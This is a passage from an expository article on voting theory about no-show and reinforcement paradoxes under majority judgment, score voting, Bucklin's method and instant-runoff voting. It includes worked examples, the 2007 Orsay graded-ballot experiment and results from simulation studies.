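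An integer program can also prove that a rule passes, provided it does not fix the number of voters. For score voting, a failure would require A's lead to be positive before a new voter joins and negative afterwards, even though that voter's ballot adds to the lead. No whole numbers meet these conditions, however many voters there are. The usual proof from score totals relies on the same reasoning.

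The three-voter example also has a counterpart on ranked ballots. Bucklin's method counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some candidate has a majority. Suppose one voter has the order C, D, A, B, E and another has B, E, A, C, D. No candidate is in the top two on both ballots, but A is third on both and wins. If a third voter with the order A, B, C, D, E joins, B is in the top two on two of the three ballots and wins, although the new voter prefers A. Brandt and colleagues find that a no-show paradox for Bucklin's method needs at least three voters and, with three voters, at least five candidates. The rated version needs only two candidates, because a voter can skip grades between candidates, while a ranking must have a candidate in every place.

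### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions. It would have rejected the false step in Kemm's argument about reinforcement with three grades.

To check the theorem that majority judgment passes participation on three grades, one would first define the tie-break as the repeated removal of medians, then prove that this gives the same ranking as the description in terms of Goods and Bads. That proof would be most of the work, because it has to cover lists of every length, odd and even. After that, only a few cases would remain to check.

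A proof assistant cannot check whether the definitions match the rule an election uses. If someone defined the median as the average of the two middle grades, the program would check theorems about that rule, which is not majority judgment. The definitions therefore have to include the details on the checklist.

### Errors in published claims and tables

Reference works often summarise these results in tables that give a yes or no for each rule and property. Even experts can be wrong about the claims behind these entries. Felsenthal and the voting theorist Hannu Nurmi claimed in 2019 that under instant-runoff voting and Bucklin's method, a voter cannot gain by abstaining if the winner beats every rival head to head. Computer searches by Brandt and colleagues found counterexamples for both rules. Felsenthal and Nurmi had overlooked that, under Bucklin's method, a rival may reach a majority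 at an earlier place when the voter abstains.

Under majority judgment, new ballots that give a candidate the top grade can make that candidate lose. In the restaurant example, both latecomers graded A Excellent and A lost. In all four paradoxes in the exhaustive search, the third voter gives the top grade to the candidate who then loses. One encyclopedia text wrongly says that a top grade can never make a candidate lose. This is true only when a voter who has already voted raises a candidate's grade to the top.

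Another encyclopedia text describes the reinforcement paradox as a case in which a candidate wins an election without carrying a single district. With three candidates, this can happen under score voting too:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in district 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Total in district 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total in both | 10 | 10 | 18 |

C wins overall after coming second in both districts. This does not violate reinforcement, because no candidate won both districts. Anyone who filled in a table from that description would wrongly mark score voting as failing it.

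Some tables have a footnote explaining that under median rules, a voter who knows how the others will vote can always cast a ballot that does them no harm and never grades a less-liked candidate above a better-liked one. Under majority judgment, the voter can give the top grade to the candidate who would win without their ballot and to everyone they like better, and the bottom grade to everyone else. This guarantee is weaker than participation because the voter needs to know who is winning and may have to give equal grades to candidates they don't like equally.

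Majority judgment satisfies participation with two or three grades but not with four or more, so a plain "no" is also incomplete. A reliable table would state the number of grades and give a set of ballots as a counterexample for each "no" and a proof for each "yes".

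## How often the paradoxes occur

In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, Balinski and Laraki accept that the no-show paradox can occur under majority judgment but call it "as a practical matter impossible". In *Judge*, they say that it happens less often than a tie in an ordinary majority vote. Balinski argues that the losing candidate's grades would have to jump at exactly the middle of the list, and reports that this never happened in experiments with about a hundred or more voters. There seems to be no published count of either paradox under majority judgment or any other graded rule, so the claim has to be judged on this argument and on the grades from real elections and juries.

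For a single voter in a large electorate, the comparison with ties is reasonable. One ballot can reverse the order of two candidates only if the numbers that decide between them differ by about one ballot or less. If every voter in a two-candidate majority vote tossed a coin, the chance of a tie would be about 8% with 100 voters and 0.08% with a million. A real lead for one candidate would make a tie in the larger electorate far less likely. "Impossible" is therefore close to the truth for one voter in a national election, but too strong for an electorate of a hundred.

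### One more judge

Juries are much smaller than that, and on a fine scale their sorted grades often change from one place to the next. The marks from the 2001 skating competition show what can happen. Here are the nine marks of Matthew Savoie and Takeshi Honda, sorted:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
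| Honda | 11.2 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Savoie and Honda both have a majority-grade of 10.8. The tie-break next compares their marks at place 6, where Savoie has 10.8 and Honda has 10.7, so Savoie ranks third and Honda fourth. Now suppose a tenth judge prefers Savoie, giving Savoie 11.2 and Honda 11.1. Both majority-grades are still 10.8, but with ten marks the tie-break next compares the marks ranked just above the majority-grade. These are 10.8 for Savoie and 10.9 for Honda, so Honda moves ahead.

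The nine marks are real, and only the tenth judge is invented. Balinski's claim about experiments with a hundred voters does not cover a jury this small, but juries are one of the main uses Balinski and Laraki propose for their method.

### Fourteen voters in Orsay

The best-documented graded ballots from a political election come from Orsay, a town near Paris. Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, describe the experiment they ran there on 22 April 2007, during the first round of the French presidential election. In three of the town's twelve precincts, people who had voted officially could then grade all twelve candidates on a six-grade scale: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and to Reject. Of the 2,360 official voters, 1,752 took part. Their 1,733 valid ballots included 1,705 different sets of grades.

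Balinski and Laraki used the ballots to calculate each candidate's grades and majority judgment ranking, and to estimate the result of every head-to-head contest. They estimated that Ségolène Royal would get 52.3% against Nicolas Sarkozy. Two weeks later she won 51.3% in the same precincts, which suggests that the grades reflected how people voted. Balinski and Laraki did not count no-show or reinforcement paradoxes, but their figures are detailed enough to partially test for them.

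François Bayrou won in the three precincts together, but Royal won in the 12th precinct, where there were 573 valid ballots. Royal and Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good there, so the largest group of voters who graded either of them above or below Good decided the result. The numbers in the first row below correspond to the published percentages. The other two rows show what would have happened if a few more or a few fewer people had voted.

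| | Royal above Good | Royal below Good | Bayrou above Good | Bayrou below Good | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 573 voters | 243 | 230 | 234 | 180 | Royal |
| 14 more vote, grading Royal Acceptable and Bayrou Poor | 243 | 244 | 234 | 194 | Bayrou |
| 14 stay away who graded Bayrou Excellent and Royal Very Good | 229 | 230 | 220 | 180 | Bayrou |

In the second row, 14 people who prefer Royal make Bayrou win by voting. In the third, 14 people who prefer Bayrou make him win by staying at home. (With the full tie-break, 13 would be enough in either case.) Neither result requires a jump at the middle of a list, because every majority-grade is still Good. Balinski's argument applies when the majority-grades differ. When they are equal, the winner depends on how far each candidate's block of Goods extends from the middle.

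The third row may describe real voters. Across the three precincts, 13.6% of voters gave Bayrou an Excellent, which would be about 78 people in the 12th precinct. Of these, 14 would need to have given Royal a Very Good, which is plausible because 26% of the voters who gave Bayrou their highest grade graded Royal Very Good. Confirming this would require the individual ballots, not just the totals.

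A larger electorate would not prevent this kind of paradox. Fourteen voters are 2.4% of the precinct. If an electorate a thousand times larger voted in the same percentages, about 13,000 like-minded voters would have the same effect. One particular voter is less likely to tip the result as the electorate grows, but a group still needs the same share of the electorate to change it.

With other real results, even groups of voters could not have caused a paradox. In the three Orsay precincts together, Royal had more Excellents than Bayrou (16.7% to 13.6%), but Bayrou led at every lower cut-off. Newcomers who prefer Bayrou cannot give Royal an Excellent, so they cannot bring Royal's extra Excellents closer to the middle, and the first difference the rule reaches always favours Bayrou. The same is true for Sarkozy, and the other nine candidates trailed Bayrou at every cut-off. Voters who preferred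 Royal or Sarkozy also could not have defeated Bayrou by staying away, because that would have taken more than 700 voters who graded Bayrou below Good, and only about 530 did.

The French poll of 991 voters that Balinski and Laraki report from April 2011 was even less vulnerable to the paradoxes. Martine Aubry won with grades that dominated those of all eleven rivals, so no ballots from people who preferred her could have changed the winner. A few such ballots with low grades would have lowered her majority-grade of Good, since only 50.7% of voters graded her Good or better, but she would still have won.

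### Random grades and spatial models

A handful of elections is too few to show how often the paradoxes occur, so researchers usually simulate thousands of electorates and count the paradoxes. The simplest design draws every grade independently and at random. Steven Brams and Richard Potthoff used a simulation to study a different paradox of graded ballots, in which the candidate with the highest average grade is not the one who beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons of voters' grades. Such a program repeatedly draws a table of grades and records whether the two winners differ. To study the no-show paradox, it would instead find the winner, add a ballot and check whether the new voter prefers the original winner to the new one.

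For very small panels, exact counting can replace the simulation. In the earlier four-grade search for majority judgment, a third voter who prefers one of two candidates joins two other voters. If the grades are random, this voter's ballot has a 0.26% chance of backfiring. On a six-grade scale the chance is 0.8%, because the longer scale leaves more room for two different grades on the same side of both medians.

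Real grades, however, are not independent draws. In Orsay, 7.4% of voters rejected Bayrou and 74.4% rejected Jean-Marie Le Pen. Random grades make all candidates equally popular on average, so they produce too many close contests.

Spatial models give preferences more structure by placing voters and candidates on a line or in a higher-dimensional space. For graded ballots, the model also has to turn distance into a grade. Balinski discusses a version in which the line runs from 0 to 1 and a voter's grade for a candidate is 1 minus the distance between them. If voters are spread evenly, exactly half of them are within 0.25 of any candidate who stands between 0.25 and 0.75, so all such candidates have the same median grade, 0.75. A simulation of majority judgment would then produce many near-ties that come from the model rather than from anything known about elections.

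A third approach draws new electorates at random, with replacement, from real ballots. With the Orsay ballots, this would preserve the links between the grades each voter gives to different candidates and show how often a result like the 12th precinct's occurs. It requires the individual ballots.

### Group no-shows under single transferable vote

Research on ranked ballots shows how much the answer depends on the model and on whether groups count. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, studies the single-winner form of that rule, also called instant-runoff voting. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until one candidate is left. A group no-show paradox exists if some set of voters, who need not have identical ballots, could get a winner they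 all prefer by staying away. Mohsin used integer programming to look for such a group in each simulated election:

| How the model generates preferences | 3 candidates, 100 voters | 9 candidates, 10 voters | 9 candidates, 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters at random points on a line, candidates evenly spaced | 31.7% | 38.6% | 96.1% |
| Single-peaked, each candidate equally likely to be a voter's favourite | 30.8% | 38.0% | 95.1% |
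| Single-peaked, each possible ranking equally likely | 0% | 14.1% | 65.7% |
| Single-crossing | 0% | 11.7% | 17.6% |

Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered so that every voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. They are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, the preference between them switches at most once along the order.

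With nine candidates, the paradox became more common as the electorate grew, the opposite of what happens for one voter. These percentages measure only how often a suitable group exists, and a program that sees every ballot can pick its members. Mohsin also tested small groups with a fixed ranking. With five candidates on a line, a single voter whose favourite was the candidate second from the left and whose next choice was the leftmost gained by abstaining in 5.5% of elections and lost in 0.9%. Three such voters gained in 14.1% and lost in 1.2%.

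None of these rates applies to majority judgment, because the paradox has a different cause there. Under single transferable vote, abstentions change the order in which candidates drop out. Mohsin finds that the group paradox never occurs with single-peaked or single-crossing preferences under rules that always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head. One rule can therefore have a rate of 96% and another a rate of zero on the same simulated voters.

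### The partition test

The older method of measuring how often the reinforcement paradox occurs is to generate two electorates separately and, if they elect the same candidate, merge them and check whether that candidate still wins. Using this method, Plassmann and Tideman found a paradox under instant-runoff voting in only about 0.02% of cases. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) starts from one election and checks whether its ballots can be split in two so that a losing candidate wins both parts.

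They do not have to try every split. Suppose A wins, B is the runner-up and C drops out first, and every voter ranks all three. Write ABC for the number of voters with that ranking, and so on. B can win both parts exactly when B's first places exceed each of these by more than 1:

- A's first places − CBA
- ACB + CAB − ABC − CBA

Similar conditions apply to C and to incomplete ballots. If A has more than half of the first places, no split produces the paradox, because A then has a majority in at least one part.

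| Elections tested | A losing candidate can win both parts |
|---|---|
| Simulated, each voter picks a ranking at random | 100% |
| Simulated, all combinations of totals for the six rankings equally likely | 24.9% |
| Simulated, voters and candidates on a line around one central peak | 16.6% |
| 132 real elections with three candidates | 19 (14.4%) |
| 416 real elections, reduced to the last three candidates | 103 (24.8%) |
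| 304 of these, splitting only between precincts | 9 (3.0%) |

The last row matters most to a candidate who has a complaint about the result. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick would have won an election held only in the two northernmost precincts, and one held only in the other fourteen, but he lost overall. Most of the splits that the test allows don't follow real divisions like these, and McCune and Wilson expect that splitting real ballots at random would give rates as low as the older method's.

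On graded ballots, the same test would involve splitting the ballots into two parts and choosing a cut-off grade for each. In each part, more than half of the voters must give the losing candidate the cut-off grade or better, and no rival may have that much support. These conditions cover every split in which the losing candidate wins both parts without a tie-break. They are linear, so an integer program could search for a split, using one yes-or-no variable per ballot.

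Majority judgment might do badly on this test, because even dominance does not protect the winner:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | All eight voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Majority-grades for A and B | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Winner | A | A | B |

B's grades dominate A's in the full electorate, so no voters who prefer B could make B lose by turning up. Yet A wins in both parts of the electorate. A result like Aubry's, which is immune to the no-show paradox, could therefore still fail the partition test.

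In Orsay, it is easy to construct one of the two parts that Royal would need to win. It can consist of the 289 voters who gave Royal an Excellent and 288 others. Royal then has a majority of Excellents in that part, and Bayrou cannot, because he received only about 236 in the whole electorate. The 288 can be voters who graded Bayrou far above Royal, which keeps them out of the other part. Whether Royal could also win among the remaining 1,156 voters depends on how individual voters combined their grades. The natural split between the 12th precinct and the other two gives no paradox, since Royal wins the 12th and Bayrou wins the other two combined.
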